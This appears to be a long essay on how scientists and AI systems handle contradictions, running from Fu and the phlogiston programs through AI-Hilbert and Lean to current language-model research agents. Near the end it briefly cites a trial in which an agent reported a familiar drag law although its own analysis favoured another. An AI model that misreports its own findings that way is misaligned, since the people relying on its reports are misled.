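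Vickers suggests that science would move faster if people could identify conflicts sooner. The two cases support this only in part. Discovering the Newtonian paradox earlier would probably have led only to an earlier version of Seeliger's law, because the ideas needed for a better repair did not exist yet.

### Consistency as a guide when data are lacking

Physicists also use consistency to judge theories that they cannot yet test. Fu argues in *Beauty Leads to Truth* that physicists who call a theory too ugly to be true often mean that it is inconsistent, or that they suspect it is. The habit matters more as experiments become slower and more expensive, because theorists then have to choose between ideas without new data.

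Steven Weinberg's attempt to modify quantum mechanics is Fu's clearest example. Weinberg added small nonlinear terms to the theory. Experimenters looked for their effects and found none, but this did not trouble him much, since the effects might have been too small to see. He gave up the idea because the terms would have allowed instantaneous signals over large distances, which special relativity forbids. The strict rule would not have required him to stop, since this was a conflict between theories, but he did so because relativity had far better support than his proposal.

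Calculations in quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charged particles, produce infinite quantities, which physicists remove by a procedure called renormalisation. Dirac objected that in sensible mathematics one neglects a quantity because it is small, not because it is infinite and unwanted. He said in 1950 that he might have thought the new ideas correct if they had not been so ugly. Richard Feynman, who helped create the theory, called the procedure "dippy" and suspected that it was not mathematically legitimate, but he kept using it. The theory's prediction of the electron's magnetism now agrees with measurement to about one part in a trillion.

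Fu asks what justifies the belief that an inconsistent theory cannot be true, and examines four answers:

- *Logic.* The usual argument is explosion. But classical logic has that rule only because it assumes from the start that no situation makes a contradiction true.
- *Observation.* Nobody has ever observed a contradiction in nature. But an inconsistent theory need not predict any contradictory observations, as the old quantum theory showed.
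- *A final theory.* If a complete theory of physics will be consistent, any inconsistent theory must be partly wrong. But the reasons for expecting a consistent final theory seem to assume the point at issue.
- *History.* Inconsistent theories have been less successful than the consistent theories that replaced them, as Bohr's atom was less successful than quantum mechanics.

Fu accepts only the historical answer. Most people will not worry about the charge that the logical answer is circular, because they see no need for an independent argument that a statement and its denial cannot both be true. But the historical answer is more useful for deciding what to do next, because it concerns success as well as truth. Fu connects it with Heinz Post's 1971 remark that a formal flaw in an old theory is the starting point for the new one.

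The historical record gives theorists a reason to look for a consistent successor, and to prefer consistent proposals when other evidence is equal. It is a much weaker reason to abandon a theory before the successor exists. If physicists in 1950 had stopped using quantum electrodynamics until somebody proved it consistent, they would have given up the most precise predictions in their field.

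## Programs built to enforce or manage consistency

Einstein and Seeliger used their own judgement when their assumptions clashed, but a program needs explicit rules for noticing a contradiction and deciding what to give up. Researchers in artificial intelligence have been writing such rules since the 1970s. The strict rule requires a program to stop when it finds a contradiction but does not specify what to do next, and these researchers' programs are useful evidence about what that next step should be.

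### STAHL and the phlogiston chemists

Most eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that was supposed to leave a body as it burned. Zytkow and Simon (1986), in *A Theory of Historical Discovery*, described a program that reconstructs how these chemists worked out what substances are made of. They called it STAHL, after the German chemist who developed the theory. Its input is a list of reactions, written as chemists of the period understood them, and its main rules are simple:

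- If A and B combine to form C, or C breaks down into A and B, then C consists of A and B.
- If a substance appears on both sides of a reaction, cancel it.
- If the components of a substance are known, put them in its place.

For example, charcoal burns in air to give phlogiston, ash and air. STAHL cancels the air and infers that charcoal consists of phlogiston and ash. Iron ore reacts with charcoal to give iron and ash. STAHL replaces the charcoal with phlogiston and ash, cancels the ash, and infers that iron consists of its ore and phlogiston. This conclusion is backwards, since the ore is the compound, but leading chemists believed the same thing for decades.

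The program had a problem with mercury. By the same reasoning as for iron, mercury consisted of its calx and phlogiston. But in the 1770s Joseph Priestley heated the calx and obtained mercury and oxygen, so each substance seemed to contain the other. This conflicts with the assumption that all compounds are made from a stock of elements, though Zytkow and Simon point out that it is not strictly a logical contradiction, because STAHL could go on substituting forever without reaching one. STAHL resolves the conflict by splitting the concept of the calx in two. It renames one of the calxes "calx-of-mercury-proper", so that mercury contains the new substance and the ordinary calx contains mercury.

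The phlogiston chemists saved their theory in a similar way. The problem with this remedy is that giving one word two meanings can remove almost any contradiction. Zytkow and Simon accept that such a concept may look empty at first, and think it is justified only if it proves useful elsewhere.

### How STAHLp revises its premises

Rose and Langley (1986), in *Chemical Discovery as Belief Revision*, built STAHLp, a successor to STAHL that revises the reported reactions instead. To do this, it records which reactions each conclusion came from. Zytkow and Simon had deliberately left such records out of STAHL because it represents a community of chemists over many decades, and even a single chemist would struggle to remember a line of reasoning from fifteen years earlier.

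Rose and Langley's main example is a dispute about potassium and caustic potash, a strong alkali. In 1807 Humphry Davy used electricity to break potash down into potassium and oxygen. Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and Louis Jacques Thénard held that potassium was the compound, because it produced potash and hydrogen when they put it in water. STAHLp received the two reactions in this form:

- **Reaction A:** potassium → potash + hydrogen
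- **Reaction B:** potash → potassium + oxygen

It then worked as follows:

1. Reaction A implies that potassium consists of potash and hydrogen.
2. Substituting this into reaction B gives potash → potash + hydrogen + oxygen.
3. Cancelling the potash leaves hydrogen and oxygen on the right and nothing on the left. Substances cannot come from nothing, so at least one premise is wrong.
4. To balance the two sides, STAHLp supposes that the chemists either overlooked each extra substance on the left or wrongly reported it on the right. With two substances, there are four possible repairs.
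5. It gives each repair a cost, which is the number of important conclusions that depend on the reactions it would change.

| Repair | Reactions changed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The potash in B also contained hydrogen and oxygen | B | 1 |
| The potash in B also contained hydrogen, and B produced no oxygen | B | 1 |
| The potash in B also contained oxygen, and A produced no hydrogen | A and B | 3 |
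| B produced no oxygen, and A produced no hydrogen | A and B | 3 |

Changing reaction A is more disruptive because STAHLp had also used it to work out the composition of water. The program arbitrarily took the first of the two least disruptive repairs, which resembles Gay-Lussac and Thénard's earlier claim that Davy's potash was damp.

The repair made the premises consistent, but Davy was right that potassium is the element. The hydrogen in reaction A came from the water, which the chemists had cancelled because water was present before and after the reaction. None of the four repairs puts the water back, so STAHLp could not have found the real mistake whichever one it chose.

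The cost rule also favors whatever the program learned first. Rose and Langley note that the order of the data becomes very important when the data conflict. In the mercury case, the lowest-cost repairs altered Priestley's new reaction, at a cost of 1. Antoine Lavoisier's idea that mercury takes up oxygen and gives off no phlogiston had a cost of 2, which would have been higher if the program had already explained other reactions with phlogiston. Rose and Langley conclude that STAHLp models ordinary science but does not account for "revolutionary science". They suggest storing the rejected repairs and counting how often later contradictions point to the same one. That would be an improvement, because the number of conclusions that rest on a reaction shows how inconvenient the reaction would be to give up, not how well experiments support it.

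STAHLp stops making inferences as soon as it finds a contradiction and resumes only after revising a premise. It still kept the phlogiston theory, because a small change to one report was enough to remove the contradiction.

### Truth maintenance

A truth maintenance system is the part of a reasoning program that records which conclusions depend on which others. Early systems kept everything the program currently believed consistent. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, dropped that requirement. He answered the argument from explosion by saying that few programs would deduce everything from a contradiction left in place, and that conclusions which do not depend on the contradiction are still useful. Programmers had insisted on consistency mainly because working out which conclusions a contradiction affected took a lot of work.

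De Kleer does this with little computation by labelling every statement with the sets of assumptions that lead to it. Suppose a program has assumptions A and C, and rules by which A implies b, C implies d, and A and C together imply e. The label of b is {A}, the label of d is {C}, and the label of e is {A, C}. When b and d turn out to be incompatible, the program records {A, C} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that clash, and deletes that set from every label. Statement e now has no support, but the program can still use b under assumption A and d under assumption C.

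DeCoste (1991) lists four conditions that a statement's label must meet. No set of assumptions in the label is a nogood, each set implies the statement, every other set that implies the statement contains one of the listed sets, and no listed set contains another. The last condition keeps labels short, but they can still become unmanageable because thirty assumptions can form more than a billion sets.

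A list of nogoods also speeds up a search. In one of de Kleer's examples, x, y and z can each be 0 or 1, y must differ from both x and z, and the program must do a slow calculation for each value before it can compare them. Trying every combination takes 24 calculations, and ordinary backtracking takes 14. A program that stores its results and its nogoods avoids eight of those 14. Once it has found that x = 0 clashes with y = 0, for instance, it never tries the two together again, whatever z is.

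De Kleer developed the idea partly to find faults in electronic circuits. The program assumes that every component works and predicts the voltages. If a measurement disagrees, the nogood lists the components behind the failed prediction, at least one of which must be faulty. Suppose one nogood contains components 1, 2 and 3 and another contains 3 and 4. If only one component is faulty, it must be component 3. Each further contradiction narrows the search, so a program that stopped at the first one would miss useful information.

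De Kleer's labels, which record the assumptions behind each result, would have preserved much of the physics that a strict agent would have lost. Bohr's formula for the hydrogen spectrum would survive its conflict with the law that accelerating charges radiate, because its label would not include that law. Pauli's contradiction would remove only results that need all three of its premises. But the early derivation of 2x as the derivative of x² would be lost, because it uses both "o is not zero" and "o is zero". Kirchhoff's diffraction formula would be lost because its derivation also uses contradictory assumptions. Chunk and permeate keeps 2x by letting an equation pass from one chunk to another without the assumption behind it. De Kleer's labels never drop an assumption, so they enforce Berkeley's lemma exactly.

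### AI-Descartes

STAHLp's data were short verbal reports, but most scientific data are numerical. In symbolic regression, a program searches for a formula that fits measurements, choosing both its form and the numbers in it. When the data are few or noisy, many formulas fit about equally well. In *AI Descartes*, Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021) therefore combined symbolic regression with a theorem prover, which tries to derive each candidate formula from axioms that state the background theory.

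If the prover cannot derive a formula, the program measures how far the formula's predictions are from those of the axioms, including for values outside the data. One formula for a planet's orbital period matched every planet in the solar system to within 0.7%, but it left out the masses of the Sun and the planet. The comparison with the axioms showed that the formula would fail for larger masses.

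AI-Descartes works only if its axioms are complete and consistent. If an axiom is missing, the prover may fail to derive a correct formula, and if two axioms contradict each other, every formula follows from them. Even with good axioms, the prover often gives no answer. In a test on gases sticking to surfaces, it derived two of fourteen candidate formulas, ruled out three and ran out of time on nine.

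Cornelio and colleagues also tested the program on time dilation, the effect in relativity by which a moving clock runs slow. If a stationary clock ticks at a frequency f₀, the same clock moving at speed v ticks at

f = f₀√(1 − v²/c²)

The program did not find this formula from atomic clock measurements. Its simplest candidate, in which the slowing is proportional to v², stays within 2% of the correct value up to a third of the speed of light.

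The program did better at choosing between theories. In one set of axioms light always travels at c, while in the other, light that leaves a moving object sideways travels at √(c² + v²), as a ball would. The prover confirmed that this "Newtonian" set is consistent, but the set implies that moving clocks do not slow down, and none of the formulas fitted to the data was compatible with it. The program handled the conflict by keeping the two theories separate and using the measurements to choose between them.

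### AI-Hilbert and contradictory axioms

A later program, AI-Hilbert, can take both assumptions about light at once. Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*, require every axiom to be a polynomial equation or inequality. Write the equations as h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0 and so on. A new law q = 0 follows from them if there are polynomials β₁, β₂, … such that

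q = β₁h₁ + β₂h₂ + …

because the right-hand side is zero whenever all the axioms hold. The β's serve as a proof, which anyone can check by multiplying out. The program searches for the law that minimises

(misfit with the data) + λ × (distance from the nearest derivable law)

where the user sets λ to decide how much the theory counts against the data.

Explosion takes a very simple form in this algebra. Suppose the axioms are x = 0 and x − 1 = 0. For any polynomial q whatsoever,

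q = q·x − q·(x − 1)

so every law has a proof and its distance from the theory is zero. Cory-Wright and colleagues note that AI-Hilbert can deduce −1 ≥ 0 from inconsistent axioms. Their solution is to limit how many axioms a derivation may use and let the program select those whose law fits the data best.

For time dilation they used a light clock, in which a pulse of light bounces between two mirrors a distance d apart. When the clock moves sideways, the light has to follow a slanted path, and L is the length of the path from one mirror to the other. A round trip takes a time t₀ in the stationary clock and t in the moving one. The axioms are:

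1. ct₀ = 2d
2. ct = 2L
3. 4L² = 4d² + v²t²
4. f₀t₀ = 1
5. ft = 1
6. 4L² = (c² + v²)t²

Axiom 3 is Pythagoras's theorem. Axiom 2 gives light its usual speed in the moving clock, and axiom 6 gives it the Newtonian speed. Together they imply that c² = c² + v², which is false for any clock that moves.

Without axiom 6, the first three axioms give c²t² = c²t₀² + v²t², which leads to Einstein's formula. Without axiom 2, the result is t = t₀, so the moving clock runs at the same rate as a stationary one. AI-Hilbert compared the possibilities with the atomic-clock data, dropped axiom 6 and returned Einstein's formula in about six seconds.

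This is a better response to a contradiction than rejecting the whole set, because it uses the evidence to decide which axiom to drop. But people had already done the hardest parts. They told the program to exclude either axiom 2 or axiom 6, so it did not need to find the conflict. They also gave the two clocks separate times, t and t₀. Einstein's great difficulty had been to see that these times might differ, but the notation already allowed for that.

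In another test, Cory-Wright and colleagues took five correct axioms for two bodies in orbit and added a false formula, which AI-Descartes had proposed for planets around other stars. The formula ignores the mass of one body. This makes little difference for a planet orbiting a star, but for two stars of equal mass it makes the period 41% too long. Given data on four pairs of stars, AI-Hilbert discarded the formula and derived Kepler's third law, which relates the period to the distance and both masses. An astronomer would still use the formula for planets, but AI-Hilbert can only include an axiom in a derivation or leave it out, and cannot mark it as a good approximation under certain conditions.

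### Missing axioms and robot scientists

AI-Hilbert can also work with an incomplete theory if it has more data. Cory-Wright and colleagues removed axioms from the orbit problem and supplied noiseless artificial data. The program needed at least 46 data points to recover Kepler's law exactly with one axiom missing, and at least 71 with all of the axioms missing.

A successor called AI-Noether searches for the missing axiom, which recovering a law this way does not supply. It starts from a formula that the known axioms do not imply and looks for additional axioms that would make them imply it. *Bridging the Gap Between Scientific Laws Derived by AI Systems and Canonical Knowledge* (2025), which introduces the program, notes that few existing tools correct or extend a theory automatically. It also lists six different theories, each with two axioms, that explain the same simple formula. Seeliger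 faced the same problem when he saw that infinitely many laws of gravity would remove his contradiction. Only further evidence can settle the choice between such candidates.

These programs also cover only a small part of science. AI-Noether and AI-Hilbert need axioms in polynomial form, whereas much of physics uses derivatives and integrals. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) nevertheless presents AI-Descartes and AI-Hilbert as examples of the reasoning that future AI scientists will need.

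Robot scientists go further by testing their hypotheses in a laboratory. *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Gower, Korovin and colleagues, 2024) describes the first of them, Adam, which studied the genes of baker's yeast. Adam had a logical model of the chemical reactions in the cell and looked for the genes that encode the enzymes driving them. Each hypothesis paired a gene with a class of enzyme, such as YER152C with class 2.6.1.39, and Adam ran experiments to test it. Adam therefore updated its model by filling in facts of one fixed form, and never had to revise the general laws.

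Adam's designers kept the model small, leaving out many facts so that the reasoning stayed manageable and produced only hypotheses the robot could test. A short list of assumptions also gives fewer opportunities for contradiction, as Bohr's theory showed.

Gower and colleagues list six qualities that make a theory good: internal consistency, consistency with other theories, accuracy, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, meaning how much further research the theory leads to. Scientists disagree about how important each one is, so whoever builds a robot scientist has to choose the weights. The strict rule amounts to giving internal consistency absolute priority over the other five. That priority is hard to defend when a theory is accurate and fruitful, as the old quantum theory was for ten years.

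### Proof checkers

The strict rule has a much stronger justification in mathematics, because one contradictory axiom would let a proof checker accept any statement. Gottlob Frege's system of logic contained such an axiom, as Bertrand Russell informed him in 1902, and a proof checker built on that system would have accepted a proof that 0 = 1.

Nobody has found a contradiction in the axioms of Lean, a proof checker that many mathematicians now use. Lean can list every axiom that a finished proof depends on. The list works much like one of de Kleer's labels and lets a reader see at once whether the author has added an axiom.

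But Lean is strict only about finished proofs. An author can write "sorry" in place of any proof, and Lean provisionally accepts the statement with a warning. A team can build a long argument on a dozen unproved statements, some of which may be false or even contradict one another, and fill the gaps in any order. If one turns out to be false, they change that part of the plan. Contradictions among the statements do no harm as long as nobody treats a theorem as proved while it still depends on a "sorry".

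The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why this freedom is useful. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but it had a serious gap, which he repaired with Richard Taylor in 1994. If he had abandoned the approach when the gap appeared, he would have given up a proof that could be repaired.

In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began leading a project to write a proof of the theorem in Lean. Its first goal was to derive the theorem from results known in the 1980s, with "sorry" standing in for the proofs of those results, so contributors could work on the newer parts of the argument without waiting for the older ones.

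Mathematicians have also relied on a theorem before its proof was complete. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, and its proof fills thousands of pages. Daniel Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that the proof was finished, but one large part, the quasithin case, had a gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled only in 2004. Mathematicians used the classification throughout that time. In Lean, every result that depended on it would also have depended on a "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof, until the gap was filled.

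A strict final check also lets a program search freely. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its developers used a language model to translate a million informal problems into Lean, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove them.

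The proof checker Lean rejects any proof that contains an invalid step, such as one that relies on a sign error a person could easily miss in a long page of algebra. A failed attempt therefore wastes little more than computing time.

A proof checker can't check whether a formal statement is the one its author had in mind. Suppose someone trying to state Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally requires n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. By explosion, anything follows about such an n, so Lean will accept a proof of the theorem. The contradiction is in the theorem's own conditions, not in Lean's axioms. The theorem is valid but applies to no actual number, and a person has to read the statement to notice the mistake.

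### Why physics and biology seldom have such a check

Cornelio, Ito and colleagues argue that methods based on Lean cannot be applied broadly in the natural sciences, because translating an informal problem into a formal statement can introduce errors and because natural scientists have no agreed set of axioms. They give the example of quantum mechanics and gravity, which are not consistent with each other.

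That example is a conflict between theories, so someone could still put each theory into a proof checker separately. The greater difficulty is that a valid proof in physics shows only what follows from the axioms. Lean would accept a proof that derives from the Newtonian axiom that moving clocks keep perfect time, and it would also accept a proof that derives Einstein's formula from the relativistic axiom. It would also accept all five steps of Bohr's derivation of the hydrogen spectrum, including the orbits that physicists later abandoned.

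Biologists can rarely state general laws that hold without exception. Gower and colleagues imagine someone who sees ten yeast cultures thrive in sugar solution and ten others die in plain water, and concludes that yeast needs sugar. But baker's yeast can also grow on ethanol, so a proof checker would derive false predictions from this supposed law.

Experiments are scientists' final check, but they are less decisive than a computer-checked proof. In the 1920s, for example, the astronomer Walter Adams reported that light from a star was reddened as general relativity predicts for light escaping strong gravity. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues note that both the measurements and the theoretical assumptions were flawed, although general relativity itself was right.

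Experiments are also slow and expensive, so a research agent cannot try thousands of doubtful ideas in a laboratory the way AlphaProof can try them on mathematical problems. It has to discard most of them before testing them, and checking for contradictions is one of the cheapest ways to do so. But the agent might then discard an idea like Kirchhoff's theory of diffraction before anyone had compared its predictions with measurements.

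## How current AI research systems screen their hypotheses

STAHLp and AI-Hilbert could detect a conflict because people had written the systems' assumptions as reactions or equations. The best-known research agents of 2025 and 2026 are built on large language models, which are programs trained to predict text, and their hypotheses are in ordinary English. A program called a scaffold supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory and sets the order of the steps. These agents usually screen for contradictions, if at all, by prompting a language model to judge whether there are any.

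The developers of four systems have described them in detail:

- **The AI Scientist**, from the company Sakana AI and its academic partners, thinks up machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about them.
- **The AI co-scientist**, from Google, proposes and ranks hypotheses, mostly in biomedicine, for people to test.
- **Robin**, from the research organisation FutureHouse, proposes drugs for a disease and analyses the results after people have tested them.
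- **Kosmos**, from the company Edison Scientific, looks for discoveries in a dataset and the related literature.

As described, none of the four systems follows the strict rule, because none has a step that derives a statement and its denial from a hypothesis and then rejects the hypothesis. Their filters mostly screen for other faults, such as lack of novelty, weak support in the literature or poor experimental results. Some of these filters probably penalize a hypothesis that conflicts with accepted theory more than one that contradicts itself, which is the reverse of what the strict rule requires.

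### Checks against the literature

The AI Scientist checks ideas against the literature only for novelty. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes how the model writes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, searches a database of papers, and discards the idea if it is too similar to published work. An idea that contradicts accepted theory is less likely to resemble earlier papers, so it may be more likely to pass this filter. The prompt also invites proposals that "challenge existing assumptions". The model then reconsiders the idea's quality, novelty and feasibility, with instructions to keep to the original unless there are "glaring issues". An obvious contradiction might count as one, but the prompt does not include an instruction to look for contradictions.

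Robin (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) first reads about a disease, then lists ten mechanisms that might cause it and finds a laboratory test for each. A language model compares the reports on these tests in pairs, and Robin keeps the top-ranked one. It then proposes thirty drugs and ranks them, also in pairs, by their scientific rationale, their pharmacology and the quality of the supporting studies. People choose which drugs to test.

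A drug whose mechanism contradicted accepted biology would have few supporting studies, so it would presumably rank low. Robin would not delete it, but in its first project, on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, people initially tested only the top five candidates. A candidate with little support could still reach the top five, though. Ghareeb and colleagues traced the selection of one, a compound called Y-27632, to a single paper showing the relevant effect in cells from human donors, and that compound led to the project's main result.

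Unorthodox ideas may also be missing before screening begins. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that criticism and ranking can only reorder ideas the language model has already produced. Since the model learned from published papers, it seldom produces ideas that contradict them. They asked twelve models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences and found that the answers converged.

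Bisht and colleagues give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a crystal diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Other scientists were hostile for years, and he received a Nobel Prize in 2011. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded his result. That is a guess, and convergence among models does not show that the ideas they leave out are good. But the worry is reasonable, because a tolerant filter is useless if no unorthodox ideas reach it.

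### The co-scientist's separate check of each assumption

Google's co-scientist comes closest to a real test for contradictions. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe the first version, built on Gemini 2.0, and Google DeepMind (2026) announced in May that *Nature* had published its latest research on the system. A scientist states a research goal, and separate agents propose, review, rank and rewrite hypotheses. One default criterion is that any contradiction with earlier literature or established knowledge must be "explicitly stated and justified". This is much milder than the strict rule, because it allows contradictions that are acknowledged and explained.

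The reviewing agent can examine a hypothesis in several ways:

- An *initial review*, without a web search, quickly discards hypotheses that are flawed, unoriginal or unsafe.
- A *full review* looks up relevant articles and examines the hypothesis's assumptions and reasoning.
- A *deep verification review* splits the hypothesis into assumptions, splits those into more basic ones, removes them from their context and judges each one separately.
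- An *observation review* considers whether the hypothesis explains existing experimental findings.
- A *simulation review* goes through the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step, looking for places where it could fail.

When an assumption fails the deep verification, the agent judges whether the hypothesis depends on it. If it does, the agent records in its review why the hypothesis may be invalid, and the system can filter the hypothesis out. If the assumption is not fundamental, the system keeps the hypothesis, which a later step can repair. De Kleer's truth maintenance worked similarly, but it used a record of what each conclusion depended on, while the co-scientist relies on a language model's judgement.

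Checking assumptions separately can miss an internal contradiction, because each assumption in a contradictory set may look fine by itself. The three conflicting claims that Einstein faced in 1905 all had good support, so separate checks would have passed them. The same is true of at least two of the three premises in Pauli's contradiction about crossed fields. Deep verification is better at finding an assumption that conflicts with accepted knowledge. The full review or the simulation, which cover the reasoning as a whole, would have to catch an internal contradiction.

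Hypotheses that pass the reviews enter a tournament. A language model compares them in pairs, with simulated debates for the leading ones, and each result changes their Elo ratings, as in chess. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) points out that the co-scientist calculates no explicit probabilities for the mechanisms it compares. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, the early robot scientist Adam did calculate such probabilities and revised them after its experiments. An Elo rating is harder to interpret than a probability, since a hypothesis could rank low because it contradicts itself, contradicts a textbook or was judged uninteresting.

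Another agent rewrites promising hypotheses and tries to fix invalid assumptions. It enters each new version in the tournament alongside the original. This is a sensible precaution, because a repair that removes a contradiction can also remove whatever made the hypothesis successful.

### Bohr's atom in the co-scientist

Suppose the co-scientist's language model knows only the physics of early 1913, and someone asks it to explain the hydrogen spectrum. One of its hypotheses is Bohr's, which accounts for Balmer's formula and the constant in it but conflicts with classical electrodynamics.

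This is a thought experiment. In the table, the middle column gives what Gottweis and colleagues document, and the right-hand column is inference.

| Step | Documented | Inferred for Bohr's hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Initial review | Quickly discards flawed hypotheses, without a web search | Might end here, since physicists knew that a circling charge should radiate |
| Full review | Checks assumptions and reasoning against published work | Could pass if it admits the conflict and offers the spectrum as its justification |
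| Deep verification | Judges each assumption out of context, then whether the hypothesis depends on any that fail | "An orbiting electron does not radiate" fails, and the hypothesis depends on it |
| Observation review | Considers whether the hypothesis explains known findings | Passes easily, because of Balmer's formula and its constant |
| Tournament | Compares pairs for novelty, correctness and testability | Uncertain: strong on novelty and testability, doubtful on correctness |
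| Rewriting | Adds new versions and keeps the original | A version that restored the radiation law would lose the stable orbits |

Deep verification is the review most likely to reject Bohr's hypothesis, because it judges assumptions one at a time. Taken alone, the assumption that an orbiting electron does not radiate had very little support. The main reason to accept it was what it predicted together with Bohr's other assumptions. The observation review would supply that reason, so the result would depend on how much weight the language model gave to each review.

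A strict agent might have treated Bohr's hypothesis better than the co-scientist would. If the agent had listed only the assumptions Bohr needed, it would have found no internal contradiction. The strict rule allows a hypothesis to conflict with another theory, but the co-scientist could reject Bohr's for that reason.

### Experiments and shared findings

The other systems rely more on data than on argument, so they mostly deal with anomalies. The AI Scientist runs its experiments as a branching tree of programs. It marks a branch as "buggy" if the code crashes or if a model that can read images finds the graphs misleading. A language model then chooses which of the remaining branches to extend, based on measured performance, the course of training and the quality of the graphs. The system will therefore tend to extend better-performing variants instead of a hypothesis that disagrees with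 the data, without anyone declaring that hypothesis false.

A failed hypothesis can also be reported as a negative result. Yamada and colleagues picked three of the system's most promising papers by hand and submitted them to a 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning. The one that scored above the acceptance threshold reported a negative result. The workshop had asked for such results, so this is weak evidence about what the system would do with a failed hypothesis elsewhere.

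One prompt tells the model to name the biggest problem with an experiment, but also includes the instruction "Never criticize the lack of statistical rigor". The stated reason is that a later step will deal with it, and the system does later repeat experiments with different random seeds to measure how much the results vary. This is close to Lakatos's advice to set a known fault aside temporarily while still planning to fix it.

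People test Robin's hypotheses, then Robin analyses the data and uses the results to propose the next round of drugs. Because its analyses vary from run to run, it can do up to ten independently and look for a consensus. When it studied how Y-27632 changed gene activity, it looked for genes that more than half of the runs had identified. A majority vote is reasonable for settling random disagreements, but not for correcting an error that every run shares.

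In its second round, Robin suggested ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, to help retinal cells clear away debris. Robin's analysis found that the drug increased this activity 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. The two analyses may have measured the activity differently, and both imply that the drug works. But anyone planning a treatment would need to know which figure to use, and the conflict was discovered only because people had done the analysis too.

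Kosmos has the most explicit shared record of findings, which Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues call a "world model" (*Kosmos*, 2025). In each cycle, the system runs up to ten literature searches and data analyses, adds summaries of the results to the record, and uses it to choose the next tasks. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code.

In a study of ageing mouse brains, Kosmos found that vulnerable neurons made less of a membrane protein as the mice aged. It tested whether related proteins made up for the loss and found that nine of them had declined too. This result led Kosmos to drop the compensation hypothesis and propose that the combined loss exposes a signal on the cell surface that prompts immune cells to eat the neuron. Later analyses, including one of an independent dataset, agreed with the new hypothesis.

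In another study, Kosmos discarded an explanation too quickly. Cooled mouse brains contained more of certain building blocks of RNA. Kosmos found that the amounts of these building blocks did not correlate with the amounts of their raw materials, so it ruled out that the cells were making them from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data recorded only amounts, not rates of production, and so could not show whether the cells were doing so.

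A shared record is a natural place to catch contradictions between findings, since different agents contribute to it and none of them has seen all the work. In describing the architecture, Mitchener and colleagues explain how Kosmos adds to the record and consults it, but they mention no step for comparing entries. Experts checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and found that 85.5% of those based on data analysis and 82.1% of those based on the literature were accurate, but only 57.9% of those that combined or interpreted results. Comparing entries might help with this last group, since undetected contradictions could be one cause of its errors, though Mitchener and colleagues mainly blame a tendency to confuse statistical significance with scientific importance.

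An agent may also disregard evidence it produced itself. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a trial in which an agent's own analysis favoured an unfamiliar law of drag, but the agent reported the familiar law because it was simpler.

### Reviewer models as a final filter

The AI Scientist finishes by sending its paper to an Automated Reviewer. A language model writes five reviews using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and combines them into a decision to accept or reject. The reviewer scores soundness, presentation and contribution, but has no separate score for consistency. *The more you automate, the less you see* compares seven systems and credits only the first version of The AI Scientist with peer review.

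Yamada and colleagues compared the automated reviewer's decisions with those of a major conference. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of accepted papers that the reviewer accepted and the percentage of rejected papers that it rejected. The automated reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. Human reviewers scored 66% in a 2021 experiment in which two committees judged the same papers.

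The overall scores are similar, but the errors are very different:

| | Rejected papers that it accepted | Accepted papers that it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 52% | 17% |
| Human reviewers, 2021 experiment | 17% | 52% |

The two rows cover different papers, so the comparison is rough, but the Automated Reviewer seems much more lenient than human reviewers. It would be a poor final check against contradictory papers. These figures do not measure how well it finds contradictions, because conferences reject many papers that are consistent but unimportant.

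Nils Dycke and Iryna Gurevych tested this more directly in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025). They altered papers so that the results, interpretations and claims were no longer consistent with one another, then compared automatic reviews of the altered and original papers. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews.

In other tests, models look for errors instead of writing a general review. For the 2025 benchmark SPOT, Guijin Son and colleagues collected 83 published papers containing 91 errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The errors include faulty equations and inconsistent data, so only some are contradictions. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among the 91.

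A newer model did much better on a different measure. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Federico Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 to search published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as errors in formulas, calculations and tables. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83%. This figure doesn't show how many mistakes the model missed. Models have improved since, so the systems of late 2026 probably do better on both measures.

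False alarms would be a bigger problem for a strict agent than for a human editor, who can check a reported error and dismiss it. Some of the unlisted errors o3 reported may have been real, but an agent that rejected a theory at every such report would have thrown out a lot of sound work.

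## Language models faced with evidence against the physics they know

When a hypothesis conflicts with the literature, either one may be wrong. Bohr and Einstein both proposed ideas that the textbooks of their day ruled out. A language model learns most of its physics from textbooks and papers, and researchers have tested in two ways whether it can abandon that physics when evidence contradicts it. Some train a model only on old texts, then show it evidence that later overturned the physics in them. Others give a current model data from an imaginary world with different laws.

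### The Hassabis test

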